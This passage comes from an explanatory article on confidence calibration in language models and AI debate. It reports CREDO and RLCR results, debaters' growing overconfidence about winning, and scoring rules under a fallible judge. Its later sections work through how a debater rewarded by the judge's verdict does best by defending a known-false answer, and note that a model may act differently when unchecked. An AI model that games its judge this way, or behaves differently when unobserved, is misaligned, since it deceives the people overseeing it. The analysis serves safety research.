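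Fan and colleagues tested how well the confidence separated right answers from wrong ones by keeping only the 80% of answers with the highest confidence. In mathematics, 96.2% of CREDO's remaining answers were right, compared with 91.0% of RLCR's. On programming problems the figures were 68.6% and 60.8%, although another method that writes its confidence as text reached 67.9%.

Even this number isn't quite the model's credence in its answer, because the training target combines the correctness of one answer with the model's average accuracy over eight attempts at the same question. With the two weighted equally, a model that had good reason to be 90% sure of a particular answer, on a question it gets right half the time, would ideally report 72.5%.

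### Confidence in winning

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, asked debaters for a different probability, their chance of winning. Ten language models debated six policy motions from assigned sides. Each debater made three speeches and privately stated its chance of winning after each one. The table gives the average stated chances from 60 debates in each condition.

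| | First speech | Second speech | Last speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% |
| Copies of one model, told that they are equally capable | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% |
| Copies of one model, told that the chance is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% |

The debaters became more confident in all three conditions, even though they had read their opponent's earlier arguments. When they knew that the chance was exactly 50%, most of the increase came after the second speech, and the further rise after the last speech was not statistically significant. The initial average was 50.0%, but individual models ranged from 36% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for GPT-4o mini.

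In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides ended up more than 75% sure of winning. In a single debate, both can have good reason to be that confident, because each stated its chance before seeing the other's latest speech and so had different information. Prasad and Nguyen therefore go too far in calling this mathematically impossible. The averages are better evidence of overconfidence, because exactly one side wins each debate, so calibrated estimates from both sides must average 50%. These models are now fairly old, and no scoring rule had rewarded them for accurate estimates, so training might reduce the bias.

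But a judge who saw a debater's accurate estimate of its chance of winning still wouldn't know what the debater believes about the question. In the earlier example with three answers, both debaters know that the proof is sound (T), but the false answer F2 beats T in 70% of debates. A debater that gives F2 against T should therefore be 70% confident of winning and 0% confident of being right, while its opponent should be 30% confident of winning and 100% confident of being right.

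### Does a scoring rule still work if the judge makes mistakes?

The RLCR reward requires someone to know whether an answer is right. In a debate, the only available label may be the judge's verdict. Suppose the judge accepts true answers 90% of the time and false ones 10% of the time. A debater with a credence of *c* in its answer then expects the judge to accept it with probability

0.9*c* + 0.1(1 − *c*) = 0.1 + 0.8*c*.

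The Brier score now rewards the debater for stating this probability instead of *c*. If the debater is 60% sure, it should say 58%, and if it is certain, it should say 90%. The most likely answer is still the best choice, and a reader who knows the judge's error rates can calculate the debater's credence: (0.58 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.6.

The correction fails if the judge makes more mistakes about some answers than others. Suppose a debater may choose T or F2, its opponent must defend the other, and the judge's verdict takes the place of correctness in the RLCR reward. The debater knows that T is true. Its expected rewards are:

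| Answer | Stated confidence | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| F2 | 70% | 0.49 |
| F2 | 0% | 0 |
| T | 30% | 0.09 |
| T | 100% | −0.40 |

The debater does best by giving the false answer with 70% confidence, and worst by telling the truth with full confidence. Over many such debates, its stated confidence would exactly match how often the judge ruled in its favor, even though every answer was false. This happens because a proper scoring rule rewards accurate forecasts of whatever label it uses, which here is the judge's verdict.

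Developers could instead let the verdict decide who wins but score the stated confidence against the truth, using questions whose answers experts can establish independently. If the judge couldn't see the confidence, the debater's expected score would be 0.7 for answering F2 with 0% confidence and only 0.3 for answering T with 100%. It would still give the false answer, but its stated confidence would show the developers that the answer was false. Like any test on known questions, this assumes that the debater behaves the same way when nobody can check its answers. RLCR's larger calibration error on unfamiliar tasks suggests that this assumption may not hold.
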